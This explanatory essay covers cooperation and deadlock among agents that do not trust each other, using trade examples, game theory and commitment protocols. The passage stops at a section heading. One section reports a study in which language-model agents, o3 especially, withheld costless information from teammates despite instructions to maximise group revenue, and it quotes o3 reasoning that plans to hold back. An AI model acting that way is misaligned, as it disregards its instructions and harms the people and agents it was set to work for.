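# Cooperation between agents that do not trust each other: safeguards and the risk of deadlock

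## What does it mean to cooperate without trust, and what is a deadlock?

Cooperation is joint action that leaves every participant better off than it would otherwise have been. An agent is any party that chooses its own actions, such as a person, a firm, a computer program or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. An agent cooperates when it does its part, and defects when it fails to do its part and keeps the gain. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) describe a cooperation problem as one where agents could raise their joint welfare but cannot easily do so, and find such problems at every scale, from merging traffic to preparing for pandemics.

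Often the obstacle to cooperation is the risk that a partner will cheat. Agents can usually limit the harm that cheating would do by using a safety net, such as payment on delivery, inspections, instalments or an escrow account. Safety nets let agents cooperate with little or no trust. However, an agent that acts only when it is safe may never act, and if its partner is equally careful, the work stops even though both want it done.

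### A trade worth $1 to each side

A customer values some goods at $11, and the merchant who owns them values them at $9. They agree on a price of $10, so each stands to gain $1. The figures come from *Enacting Protocols by Commitment Concession* (Yolum and Singh, 2007), a paper on software agents that make promises to one another.

Somebody has to go first. If the customer pays first, she stands to lose $10 until the goods arrive. If the merchant ships first, he stands to lose goods worth $9 until the money arrives. An agent's exposure is the most it would lose if its partner defected at that moment, so it can change as the trade proceeds. When the customer pays first, her exposure rises from zero to $10 and returns to zero on delivery, while the merchant is never exposed because he has the money before he ships.

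How reliable must the merchant be before she should pay first? Let *p* be the probability that he ships after receiving the money. With probability *p* she gains $1, and with probability 1 − *p* she loses $10. Paying first beats walking away if

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 10 > 0, that is, if *p* > 10/11, or about 91%.

A merchant who ships first risks $9 to gain $1, so he needs a customer who pays with a probability above 9/10. One default by the other side wipes out the customer's profit from ten good trades, or the merchant's from nine. A customer who pays first loses an average of 65 cents per trade with a merchant who delivers 85% of the time, though that rate may sound dependable.

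In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist Coleman compares the decision to a gambler's and gives the general rule that an agent should place trust if *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than L/G, where *p* is the chance that the trust is honoured, L the possible loss and G the possible gain. The rule assumes that the agent neither likes nor dislikes risk; a customer who dislikes risk would want better odds than 10 to 1. It also assumes that she knows the odds. One of Coleman's examples is a merchant banker who committed £200,000 after a telephone call from a Norwegian shipowner, with no contract signed. The banker knew exactly what he could lose, but he knew less about the gain, which lay in future business, and least about the chance of repayment. On Coleman's account, much of a lender's work is gathering information that moves the estimate of *p* well above or below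 the threshold.

Changing the price helps only a little. At a price of P dollars, the customer's threshold is P/11 and the merchant's is 9/P, so a discount makes it easier for the customer to go first but harder for the merchant. Only one of them has to go first, and the price could favor whoever does. But even if the first mover received the whole $2 of joint gain, the threshold would fall only to 9/11, or 82%. It stays high because each side risks a large amount for a small gain, as happens in many ordinary trades.

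### Temptation and assurance

The agent that moves second has an incentive to cheat. A merchant who already holds the $10 ends up $1 ahead if he ships and $10 ahead if he does not. Unless honesty, the law or the hope of future business stops him, he keeps both the money and the goods, so a customer who foresees this does not pay.

Game theorists study the same temptation in the prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects, each of whom gets a lighter sentence by testifying against the other, whether or not the other testifies. The $10 trade becomes a prisoner's dilemma if both parties must act at the same time, without seeing what the other does. Each cell lists the customer's result first.

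| | Merchant ships | Merchant keeps the goods |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer pays** | +$1, +$1 | −$10, +$10 |
| **Customer keeps her money** | +$11, −$9 | $0, $0 |

The customer does better by not paying, whether the merchant ships ($11 against $1) or not ($0 against −$10). The merchant likewise does better by not shipping, which saves him $9 whether or not she pays. So both defect and get nothing, though each would have gained $1 if both had cooperated. More confidence in the merchant would not change the customer's choice, because she would gain by keeping her money even if she were certain he would ship.

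Confidence mattered at the 10/11 threshold but not here because not paying has different consequences in the two cases. When she moves first, she gets no goods unless she pays, so she compares a risky trade with no trade. When both move at once, the goods may come even if she does not pay. Taking turns removes the first mover's temptation to take the goods without paying, so that agent needs only assurance about the other.

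The stag hunt, a game named after a passage in Rousseau, is a purer case of the need for assurance. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) sets the payoffs at 4 for hunting stag with a partner, 0 for hunting stag alone, and 3 for hunting hare.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
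| **Hunter hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter whose partner hunts stag gains nothing by deserting, since a share of the stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3. Cooperation is therefore stable once both hunters expect it. Hunting hare together is also stable, because a lone stag hunter gets nothing. If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, the stag is the better choice only when 4*p* > 3, so *p* must be above 3/4. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and puts the chance at one half, expects 2 from the stag and takes the hare. Two such hunters each get 3 instead of 4, even though neither was tempted to cheat.

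The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Dafoe and colleagues point out that talk can be enough in a stag hunt, because a hunter who says "stag" and is believed then does best by hunting stag. In the simultaneous trade, a merchant who meant to cheat would also promise to ship, so the customer learns little from the promise alone. Cooperation there requires a change in the payoff from defecting.

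Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can remove the temptation to defect against a cooperative partner. Skyrms gives an example in which the same partners have a 60% chance of meeting again after each round. He allows only two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the partner defects and then retaliate. Against a retaliator, cooperating yields an expected 7.5 over the whole series and defecting yields 7. Against a partner who always defects, starting out cooperatively yields 4 and defecting yields 5. The repeated game is therefore a stag hunt, where each agent still needs assurance that its partner will cooperate. On these numbers, an agent should cooperate only if it puts the chance of meeting a retaliator above two-thirds.

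Small games like these isolate a motive, which makes them useful for reasoning but weaker as tests of an agent's character. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns against reading much into the choices that AI systems based on large language models make in the prisoner's dilemma. The game was probably in the system's training data, its choice may change with the wording, and it may "cooperate" only because it is bad at pursuing the goal it was given.

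### Trust, and cooperation without it

People and firms, too, can act in ways that don't reflect what they believe about a partner. Suppose the customer thinks the merchant is 85% likely to ship. She still refuses to pay first, because the trade requires 91%. A merchant who ships only after the money has reached his account cooperates fully without needing any opinion of her honesty.

Researchers have used the word "trust" for several of these things. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of interpersonal Trust*, describe one tradition that treats trust as behaviour, such as a cooperative move in a game, and another that treats it as a state of mind. Coleman's view is close to the first, since he treats placing trust as an action by which one party puts resources at another's disposal. In 1998, the management scholars Rousseau, Sitkin, Burt and Camerer instead defined trust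 as an intention to accept vulnerability, based on positive expectations of the other party (quoted in the blog post *what is trust*, 2011). They add that trust can lead to behaviour such as cooperation and to choices such as taking a risk, but is neither.

In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argue that an agent's beliefs about its partner determine its degree of trust. The agent's yes-or-no decision to rely on the partner depends on whether that degree passes a threshold, which varies with the agent's attitude to risk. They also object to reducing the beliefs to a single number. They concede that if trust were only a probability, the economist Oliver Williamson would be right to call the word redundant. But they argue that the reasons behind the number matter, above all whether a partner might fail because it is unable or because it is unwilling.

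The failure rate is enough to calculate the threshold, but choosing a safeguard also requires knowing why the failures happen. A dishonest merchant and a disorganised one may both fail to deliver one order in ten, but a penalty that deters the dishonest merchant will not recover the parcels the disorganised one has lost.

Belief, trust and cooperation are therefore distinct. The belief is the estimate *p*. Trust is readiness to accept exposure to a partner. In models of monitoring, less checking indicates more trust, and Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, treats reduced checking as accepted risk. Cooperation is doing one's part, with or without that belief or trust.

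Trust in this sense limits how much an agent should risk. By Coleman's rule, the limit is G × *p*/(1 − *p*). A customer who puts the merchant's reliability at 80% and expects to gain $1 should therefore risk no more than $4, but the trade requires her to risk $10. A safety net, such as a $7 refund guaranteed by someone she relies on, reduces her exposure to $3 and her threshold for the merchant's reliability to 75%. She can then pay first, even though her estimate of the merchant's reliability is still 80%.

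### Deadlock and its lookalikes

The customer could also protect herself completely, at no expense, by refusing to pay until the goods arrive. The merchant could do the same by refusing to ship until the money arrives. Either rule works well if the other party is willing to go first. When both follow their rules, as in an example from Yolum and Singh, each waits for the other and neither gets the $1.

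That is a deadlock, a standstill in which all parties would gain from going on, but each waits for another to act before taking its own next step. The parties form a wait cycle, a closed chain in which each waits for the next. The chain here has two links, but it can have many more. A deadlock can happen even when both traders are honest and fully intend to keep their side of the deal. Neither can tell from the other's waiting whether the other is honest, so the deadlock lasts as long as they keep to their rules.

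A stall is any halt of worthwhile cooperation that a safety net causes, so a deadlock is one kind of stall. A halt is not a stall if the cooperation wasn't worthwhile. If the merchant delivers only six times in ten, paying him first loses the customer $3.40 per trade on average, so the safety net is working as intended when she refuses. But an honest merchant may have no track record. If the customer estimates an 85% chance that he will deliver and declines, her refusal is reasonable given what she knows, but a good trade is lost. That is a stall but not a deadlock, since she is no longer waiting for anything. She can't tell whether she has missed a good trade or avoided a cheat. Losses from caution are therefore hard to measure, because missed trades, unlike thefts, don't appear in the accounts.

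Computer scientists also distinguish deadlock from livelock, in which the parties keep acting but make no progress. Two people who meet in a corridor and repeatedly step aside in the same direction are in a livelock. So are a customer and a merchant who keep sending each other new draft contracts, each asking the other to go first. An observer can miss a livelock because the parties are so active. Prodding the parties to act can end a deadlock if one of them then moves first, but parties in a livelock are already acting and need to stop matching each other's moves.

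Game theorists also use the name "Deadlock" for a two-player game that is not a deadlock in the sense defined here. Suppose the customer values the goods at only $8, the merchant still values them at $9, and the proposed price is $8.50. Each would lose 50 cents if both performed. Each would most like to receive the other's part for nothing, but both prefer no trade (mutual defection) to a completed one. A simple way to distinguish the two cases is to ask whether the parties would welcome an outsider who could make both perform at the same instant. Both would in a true deadlock, but in the game called Deadlock both would object.

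### The main safety nets and how they stall

| Safety net | Stall it can cause |
|---|---|
| Withholding cooperation until the partner seems reliable | Good trades with honest but unproven partners never begin |
| Conditional commitment: a promise to act if a stated condition comes true | Each promise waits for the other's condition |
| Reading the partner's program before acting | Each program tries to predict the other, and neither finishes |
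| Dividing the work into small steps | A foreseeable defection at the last step discourages the first |
| Monitoring | Checks use up the gain, or work queues for approval |
| Reciprocity: treating a partner as it has treated oneself or others | One mistake sets off a run of retaliation |
| Escrow: a third party holds what each side gives until the terms are met | The goods or money stay frozen while someone withholds confirmation |

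## What is lost when an agent withholds cooperation?

The simplest safeguard is refusal. A customer can refuse to pay without a contract or any knowledge of the merchant. She can refuse at the outset, leave after a bad experience, or take her money to another merchant. Refusing an honest merchant in the $10 trade costs her only $1, but it costs more if the two would have traded many times, because one refusal can end the whole series.

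### Games that players may leave

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, both players have to play. Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, let laboratory subjects choose whether to enter each game. Total earnings rose, and subjects who intended to cooperate did better relative to those who intended to defect. The cooperators were more willing to enter, so they met one another more often, though they had no special ability to recognise defectors. They may have been more willing because of false consensus bias, the tendency to assume that strangers are like oneself, which would make cooperators more optimistic than defectors about a new partner.

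Nosenzo and Tufano's *Entry or Exit?* (2015) compared declining to enter a game with leaving it later. Two players each received 20 tokens. A token was worth 3 points to its owner if kept, or 2 points to each player if put in a shared account. Each player earned 80 points if both contributed everything and 60 if both kept everything. In one version, either player could decline the game beforehand. In another, either could cancel it after they saw each other's contributions. Declining or cancelling gave both players 61 points.

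The right to cancel raised contributions, but the option to decline had no effect on them. The subjects showed false consensus bias, but it did not affect who entered. The payoffs explain why cancelling worked. A player who keeps all 20 tokens while the partner contributes 20 earns 100 points and leaves the partner with 40. If the partner cancels, both get 61, which is less than the 80 the free-rider would have earned by contributing. This threat works only if the partner can get the contribution back. A customer who has already paid a merchant $10 can leave only after losing it, though leaving limits her loss to one trade.

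Exit can also reduce the players' joint earnings. When only one player contributes, the pair earns 140 points, but cancelling leaves them with 122. Haesevoets, Bostyn and colleagues (2018), in *Decision making in the prisoner's dilemma game*, had the same people play with and without an exit option and found that joint earnings were generally lower with it. The size of the effect depended strongly on the payoffs, which may be why the result differs from Orbell and Dawes's. A high rate of cooperation among players who stay is therefore weak evidence that exit helps, because it leaves out the gains lost by those who left.

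In large populations, the option to stay out of a joint project can revive cooperation even if nobody can identify the cheats. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) models a project in which each cooperator pays $1 into a pool. The pool is multiplied by *r* and shared equally among all *S* participants, including defectors, who paid nothing. Each dollar therefore returns *r*/*S* dollars to the person who paid it. With *r* = 3 and six participants, that is 50 cents, so a selfish participant pays nothing. "Loners" stay out and receive a small fixed income, which is more than they would earn among defectors but less than among cooperators.

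The three strategies then follow one another in a cycle. Defectors prosper when most people cooperate, but once defectors are common, staying out pays better. When most people stay out, the few groups that form are small, and in a group of two each dollar returns $1.50 to the person who paid it. Contributing is then profitable, so cooperation recovers until defectors multiply again. Hauert (2005) reports in *Volunteering in Public Goods games* that Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski confirmed the cycle in an experiment.

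In this model, the option to leave prevents a permanent collapse. But when players meet at random and imitate those who earn more, all three strategies earn the loner's income on average over time, so people do no better than if the joint project had never existed.

Having to change partners can also hurt honest agents. Nosenzo and Tufano describe models in which anyone who leaves a partnership joins a pool of unattached players. Cooperators tend to stay with partners who treat them well, so the pool fills with free-riders. The prospect of returning to the pool discourages cheating, but an honest agent may be there for innocent reasons. A merchant whose regular customer has moved away, for example, looks like the cheats whose customers left them, so new customers have good reason to refuse him.

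### Why mistaken distrust lasts

A customer who wrongly distrusts a merchant never pays him, so she never sees the delivery that would have changed her mind, whereas misplaced trust is exposed when the goods fail to arrive. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and may then avoid cold ones too. They show that repeating what has worked creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or new ones, even when the agent does not dislike risk. An agent that learns more slowly, or remembers less reliably, is more willing to try such options, but it also stays longer with bad ones.

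*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias also appears when a bad impression leads an agent to deal with a partner less often, without refusing outright. In one example, the results of dealing with a partner have a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The agent tries the partner twice. If those two results average above zero, it tries ten more times, and otherwise only once more.

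Suppose the first two results average +1. Ten more results, worth zero on average, bring the expected overall average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, a single further result raises the expected average only to −2/3. Early bad luck therefore affects the final average more than early good luck does. Over all possible starts, the final average is −0.141, and about 59% of agents end up with a negative impression of the partner.

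Agents that weigh their evidence correctly by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, avoid part of the problem. Denrell proves that their beliefs are right on average. But in his model with normally distributed values and results, most of them still end up too pessimistic, while a minority with good early experiences end up further above the average than the rest are below it.

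*Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010) tested whether one-sided feedback helps explain why people underestimate how trustworthy strangers are. Participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each of them in a game for money. One group learned how a person had behaved only if they had trusted that person. A second group learned this whatever they decided, and a third received no feedback.

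In *The Trust Gap*, the psychologist Jeremy Dean describes a study in which 120 participants watched 56 videos and had €7.50 at stake. Dean says that trusting the person in a video could turn the money into €30, which that person could then choose to share equally. Participants expected 52% of the people to share, but 80% did. Those who received feedback on everyone raised their estimate to 71% and trusted 70.1% of the time. The other two groups gave lower estimates. Trusting meant risking €7.50 to gain €7.50, so at the true rate of 80%, participants gave up an average of €4.50 each time they refused.

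Low estimates of trustworthiness might be useful if wrongly trusting someone is worse than wrongly refusing. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* mentions this explanation, which is called error management theory. But the customer's 10/11 threshold already allows for the difference between losing $10 and gaining $1, so if she also lowers her estimate of the merchant to be safe, she counts the same danger twice.

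People don't always act on their pessimism. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer review two studies in which participants could keep $5 or hand it to a stranger, who would receive $20 and could return $10. On average, participants put the chance of getting money back at 45% in one study and 59% in the other. For a lottery with the same stakes, they required at least a 62% and 75% chance of winning. Judging by each participant's own answers, only 30% should have handed over the money, but 64% and 56% did. Dunning and colleagues attribute the difference largely to a social norm against questioning a stranger's character. People who follow this norm therefore get some evidence about strangers that they would have missed by acting on their own estimates. People who discuss the decision in a group trust less, so a committee may miss more good partners than its members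 would if each decided alone.

### What is a trial worth?

Paying an untested merchant buys information as well as goods, and the information is worth more when more trades lie ahead. Suppose that a merchant either always delivers or never does, and that the customer puts the chance that he is reliable at *q*. They could trade up to *N* times. She pays first each time and leaves for good if he cheats. A reliable merchant brings her $*N* in total, while a cheat costs her $10 once. A trial is justified if

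*qN* − 10(1 − *q*) ≥ 0, that is, if *q* ≥ 10/(*N* + 10).

| Possible trades | Chance of reliability needed to justify a trial |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 90 | 10% |

A customer who thinks there is an 85% chance that the merchant is reliable should refuse a single trade but accept if she expects two. If she thinks the chance is only 50% but twenty trades are possible, she loses $4.50 on average on the first trade. The other nineteen together gain her $9.50 on average, because she makes them only if he delivered the first time, so the expected gain from all twenty is $5.

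The customer may not know how many trades there will be. If the continuation probability, the chance that the same partners will trade again, is 95%, she can expect twenty trades with a reliable merchant, and the threshold is again one third. At 50%, she can expect only two, and the threshold rises to 83%. The calculation also assumes that she can afford to lose $10. If that loss would bankrupt her, she cannot count on later trades to make up for it.

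The rule fails worst when a merchant behaves well until the stakes rise. Suppose the customer thinks that 80% of merchants are honest, 10% never deliver, and 10% deliver small orders while waiting for a large one. A first small delivery rules out the merchants who never deliver, so the chance that her merchant is honest rises to 8/9, or 89%. Nineteen more small deliveries leave it at 89%, because a merchant waiting for a large order would have made them too. She now considers a $100 order that would gain her $10. The threshold for paying first is still 10/11, or about 91%, so she should refuse to pay first, even though he has delivered every order. Raising the stakes gradually might expose such a merchant earlier, at a smaller loss.

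If the stakes stay the same, a cheat who cooperates for longer before cheating does less net harm. For example, if a customer gains a tenth of the price from each delivery, a merchant who delivers ten times and then keeps the eleventh payment leaves her where she started.

Honest mistakes can lead a customer to abandon a good merchant. A merchant who delivers 95% of the time earns her an average of 45 cents per trade, even when she pays first. If she leaves after a single failure, she is more likely than not to have left by the fourteenth order. Giving every merchant a second chance would keep more of the good ones, but each merchant who never delivers would then cost her $20 instead of $10.

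Trials can also change who applies for them. If cheats know that a customer tries every newcomer once, they have a reason to seek her out and to return under new names. This lowers *q*, perhaps below the threshold at which trials are worthwhile.

A customer might learn about a merchant from other customers instead of risking a purchase herself. The web page *Hot Stove Effect* points out that social life corrects some mistaken avoidance, because people encounter things that their friends choose or their bosses require. Reviews and references can likewise tell a customer about merchants she would have refused. But if every customer waits for someone else to try a new merchant, no reviews appear and the customers are deadlocked.

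### Withholding when help is free

An agent may also withhold cooperation when it has nothing to fear from its partners. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* with language-model agents, which are AI systems that choose actions as well as produce text. Ten agents work for 20 rounds and start with different parts of a set of 100 pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks at a time. Every task requires four pieces, and other agents usually hold most of them at the start.

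A public directory shows who has each piece of information. Requests and transfers are free, and a sender keeps its own copy. An agent's revenue depends only on the tasks it completes, so it neither loses nor gains by sending information. All the agents have instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always requests what it needs, sends what others request and submits finished tasks at once completes about 204 tasks.

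Yadav and colleagues tested eight models in five runs each, with ten copies of the same model in every run. They then automated either the requests or the sending to find out where the work broke down. They also tried two main remedies. One told agents to request what they needed, send what others asked for, and submit completed tasks immediately. The other paid a sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task. In the table, the first three columns of figures show tasks completed as a percentage of the program's total, and the last two show the change from normal play.

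| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Sending automated | With explicit steps | With sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | +2.4% | +1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | +5.9% | −4.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | +25.3% | +19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | +78.0% | +46.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | +99.3% | +74.5% |
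| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | +20.6% | +9.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | +82.6% | +190.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | +64.4% | +20.3% |

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of withholding. Its agents completed almost every possible task when the system sent information for them, which shows they could do the rest of the work. When the system made the requests and left the sending to the agents, output stayed at about 15%. A search of the agents' written reasoning found explicit withholding, bargaining or self-priority in 39.3% of o3's entries and in none from Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini-2.5-Pro. One o3 entry reads, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need," although the agent would have kept its copy after sending. If all ten agents followed that plan, each would wait for another to send first, and they would deadlock even though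 sending put nothing at risk.

The evidence is less clear for other models. Output from o3-mini fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when the system automated its requests, but only 0.1% of its reasoning entries contained language of this kind. It also submitted a smaller share of the tasks it could finish, so withholding cannot explain the whole drop. The eight models show no clear link between general ability and performance, but such a small sample is weak evidence that none exists. All eight date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models.

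The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, which suggests that the agents needed a reason to send. Explicit steps helped GPT-5-mini more than the bonus did, although sending had appeared to be its main weakness in the automated tests. Yadav and colleagues also hid the other agents' revenues, the public messages and each agent's record of its past reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini's output more than doubled from a very low level, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15%, perhaps because its agents had used some of that information to coordinate.

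## Why do conditional promises lock, and how can the lock be broken?

A customer who will not pay an unproven merchant first can instead promise to pay if he ships. She owes nothing unless the goods arrive, and her promise shows him that she wants to trade. The merchant can protect himself too, by promising to ship if she pays. Each has then offered to do what the other wants, but he does not ship and she does not pay.

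Software agents that trade on behalf of companies may make many conditional promises to several partners at once, so their designers need to know in advance which sets of promises will lock. Wan and Singh (2005) developed a notation and a test for this purpose in *Formalizing and Achieving Multiparty Agreements via Commitments*.

### Why neither promise takes effect

Each commitment has a debtor, who makes the promise, and a creditor, who receives it. C(customer, merchant, Pay) means that the customer promises the merchant that she will pay. C(customer, merchant, Ship → Pay) means that she promises to pay if the merchant ships. Wan and Singh call a set of such promises an agreement and derive its consequences using four rules. In the table, ⇒ means "follows at once" and ⇢ means "follows eventually".

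| Rule | Formal statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Cᵢ ∈ A ⇒ Create(Cᵢ) | Every promise in agreement A is in force from the start |
| E2 | Create(C(x, y, p)) ⇢ Discharge(C(x, y, p)) | An agent eventually carries out an unconditional promise |
| E3 | Discharge(C(x, y, p)) ⇒ p | Once the agent has carried it out, the thing promised is true |
| E4 | e and Create(C(x, y, e → p)) ⇒ Create(C(x, y, p)) | When its condition comes true, a conditional promise becomes unconditional |

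Suppose first that the merchant unconditionally promises to ship, while the customer promises to pay if he ships. Both promises are in force (E1), and the merchant eventually ships (E2 and E3). The customer's condition is now true, so she owes the money (E4) and pays (E2 and E3).

Now put a condition on the merchant's promise too:

C(customer, merchant, Ship → Pay)

C(merchant, customer, Pay → Ship)

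Rule E1 again puts both promises in force. Rule E2 applies only to unconditional promises, and both of these are conditional. Rule E3 applies only after an agent has carried out a promise. Rule E4 would make the customer's promise unconditional if the merchant had shipped, and the merchant's if the customer had paid, but neither has happened. No further rule applies, so nothing changes.

The rules lock even honest agents, because E2 assumes that agents always do what they owe, and neither agent has broken a promise. Read literally, Wan and Singh's definition of a "satisfiable" agreement allows the locked pair, since it requires only that each action happen if its condition is met. Their proofs use a stricter test of whether the actions can happen at all.

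### Waiting for a deed or for a promise

The customer could attach a milder condition and promise to pay as soon as the merchant promises to ship:

C(customer, merchant, C(merchant, customer, Ship) → Pay)

If he makes that promise without conditions, E4 immediately makes hers unconditional too, and the payment and the shipment can then happen in either order. Wan and Singh call her dependence on his promise a soft dependency, and dependence on the shipment itself a hard dependency. The soft dependency is easier to satisfy, but she may have to pay $10 before the goods arrive.

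Wan and Singh find locks in larger agreements by drawing an agreement diagram, in which each agent is a point and each promised action is a line between points. Solid lines stand for hard dependencies and dotted lines for soft ones. A loop of solid lines is a wait cycle.

Take a farmer, a miller and a baker, each with goods in stock. The farmer will supply grain to the miller once he has bread from the baker. The miller will supply flour to the baker once he has the grain, and the baker will supply bread to the farmer once he has the flour. This is Wan and Singh's three-agent example with names in place of letters:

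C(farmer, miller, Bread → Grain)

C(miller, baker, Grain → Flour)

C(baker, farmer, Flour → Bread)

None of the three deliveries can ever happen. If the grain ever arrived, there would be a first time it did. But the farmer sends grain only after receiving bread, the baker sends bread only after receiving flour, and the miller sends flour only after receiving grain. Grain would therefore have to arrive before the first time it arrived, which is impossible. The same argument works for the flour, for the bread, and for a cycle of any length.

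Extra requirements do not break the lock, because if the farmer wants both bread and a signed receipt, he is still waiting for the bread. Wan and Singh therefore state the theorem for cycles whose agents have only AND conditions, meaning that each agent requires everything on its list. An OR condition can break the lock. A baker who will accept either flour or a bank's guarantee can act once he has the guarantee. In a second theorem, Wan and Singh show that the lock remains if every such alternative also lies on a cycle of hard dependencies, as it would if the bank gave its guarantee only after the baker had delivered.

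The proof also assumes that agents deliver only when a promise obliges them to. If a farmer sends grain anyway, the cycle starts. It also starts if an outsider gives him a loaf, provided the farmer's promise requires only that he have bread.

Promises about promises can also lock. If the customer will commit to paying once the merchant commits to shipping, and the merchant will commit to shipping once the customer commits to paying, E4 produces no unconditional promise from either of them. Wan and Singh point out such cycles of dotted lines but do not analyse them.

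### Who takes the risk when the cycle breaks

Wan and Singh describe three procedures for breaking a cycle of hard dependencies, which differ in who becomes exposed and to whom. To compare them, suppose each delivery costs the supplier $9 and is worth $11 to the recipient, so every agent gains $2 if the cycle is completed. Suppose also that each agent thinks each of the others has a 90% chance of doing what it owes, independently of the rest.

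The first procedure is two-phase commit, which Wan and Singh adapt from distributed databases, where it ensures that either every part of a transaction takes effect or none does. Here a coordinator asks all three agents whether they would drop their conditions. If all answer yes, the coordinator tells them so, and each replaces its conditional promise with an unconditional one. If any agent answers no, the old promises stand and the cycle remains.

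An agent can safely vote yes without knowing how the others will vote, because its vote has no effect unless they also agree. Nobody has to commit first, so the coordinator avoids the cycle of promises about promises. But the vote doesn't guarantee that anyone will deliver, and a baker who has voted yes can still keep his bread. The farmer now sends grain without waiting and, with a supplier who is 90% reliable, expects to gain 0.9 × $11 − $9 = $0.90. The other two are in the same position. To avoid an expected loss, each needs a supplier who is at least 9/11, or about 82%, reliable.

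In the second procedure, unconditional yield, one agent goes first. If the farmer sends the grain, the miller owes flour, and the baker owes bread once he has the flour. The farmer takes all the risk, because the miller and the baker each receive goods before parting with any. Under Wan and Singh's rules he relies on both partners, though they describe him as relying on the baker, who owes him the bread. If the miller keeps the grain, the baker receives no flour and owes the farmer nothing. The farmer thinks each partner is 90% reliable, but he gets his bread only if both perform, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. He therefore expects to lose 9 cents by going first and should refuse.

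Going first is riskier in longer cycles because each additional agent might fail. Even if every partner were 99% reliable, going first would be worthwhile only in cycles of 20 agents or fewer.

Conditional yield, the third procedure, divides the risk between two agents. The farmer agrees to send grain if the baker promises him bread without conditions:

C(farmer, miller, C(baker, farmer, Bread) → Grain)

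C(miller, baker, Grain → Flour)

C(baker, farmer, Bread)

The baker may still wait for the flour before he delivers, but he now owes the bread even if the flour never comes. The farmer therefore depends only on the baker, and the baker only on the miller. Each expects to gain 90 cents.

| Procedure | Exposed agent | Whose default would hurt it | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase commit | Farmer | Baker | $0.90 |
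| | Miller | Farmer | $0.90 |
| | Baker | Miller | $0.90 |
| Farmer yields unconditionally | Farmer | Miller or baker | −$0.09 |
| Farmer yields conditionally | Farmer | Baker | $0.90 |
| | Baker | Miller | $0.90 |

The agents may then disagree about who should yield. The baker would rather have the farmer go first without asking for a promise, since the baker then risks nothing. In Wan and Singh's version with a coordinator, the first agent to volunteer to yield unconditionally must do so, which gives an agent that wants to avoid yielding a reason to answer slowly. If all three do this, they are waiting for one another again.

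With a coordinator, agents that are ready to yield must wait for the result of the vote, and if the coordinator fails, the procedure stops for everyone. Wan and Singh therefore also outline a version without one. Each agent sends its name to the agents it depends on, which add their own names and pass the list on. An agent that receives a list containing its own name knows that it is in a cycle and can decide for itself whether to yield, and how far. This saves time when an agent is willing to yield, but two agents might discover the cycle at the same moment and both yield, together taking more risk than necessary.

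### Limits on the order of events

Suppose now that the baker has no bread and must bake some from the miller's flour. A two-phase commit would leave him with an unconditional promise of bread, and the promises would allow a plan in which he must deliver the bread before he gets the flour. Wan and Singh add a condition, which they call protocol safety, to rule out such plans. They list the required orderings in a global policy, where Flour → Bread, for example, means that the bread can come only after the flour. An agreement is protocol safe if every sequence it permits follows the policy.

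Two-phase commit and the conditional yield both fail this test here because they remove the condition from the baker's promise. The farmer's unconditional yield passes because it permits only the sequence grain, flour, bread, but it loses the farmer 9 cents on average. Protocol safety concerns only the order of events, so it gives no protection against a miller who keeps the grain.

The policy can contain a cycle. If the customer's company forbids payment before delivery and the merchant's forbids shipment before payment, every possible sequence breaks a rule, so yielding cannot help. One company has to change its rules, or the two have to agree on an arrangement that satisfies both sets of rules, such as escrow. A coordinator that knows all the rules can detect the problem in advance. Without a coordinator, each agent would need to learn the rules that affect it, and Wan and Singh left finding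 an efficient way to do this to later research.

Agents may also disagree about which promises are in force. *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009) describes a bookseller who offers Alice a book for $12. She sends the money while his message withdrawing the offer is on its way to her. Alice believes he owes her the book, but he believes her payment came too late. Her $12 is at risk even though both acted in good faith. Chopra and Singh propose settling beforehand whether a payment overrides a cancellation or the reverse.

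They also give a case where a promise is not acted on even though its condition has come true. Alice has promised to meet Bob at the lake if the sky is clear. Bob can see that it is, but Alice is in a basement and cannot. Their rules require Bob to tell her. Without that message, Bob could wait at the lake while Alice, who intended to come, stayed in the basement, and a search for cycles would not reveal the cause.

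### Taking turns to strengthen promises

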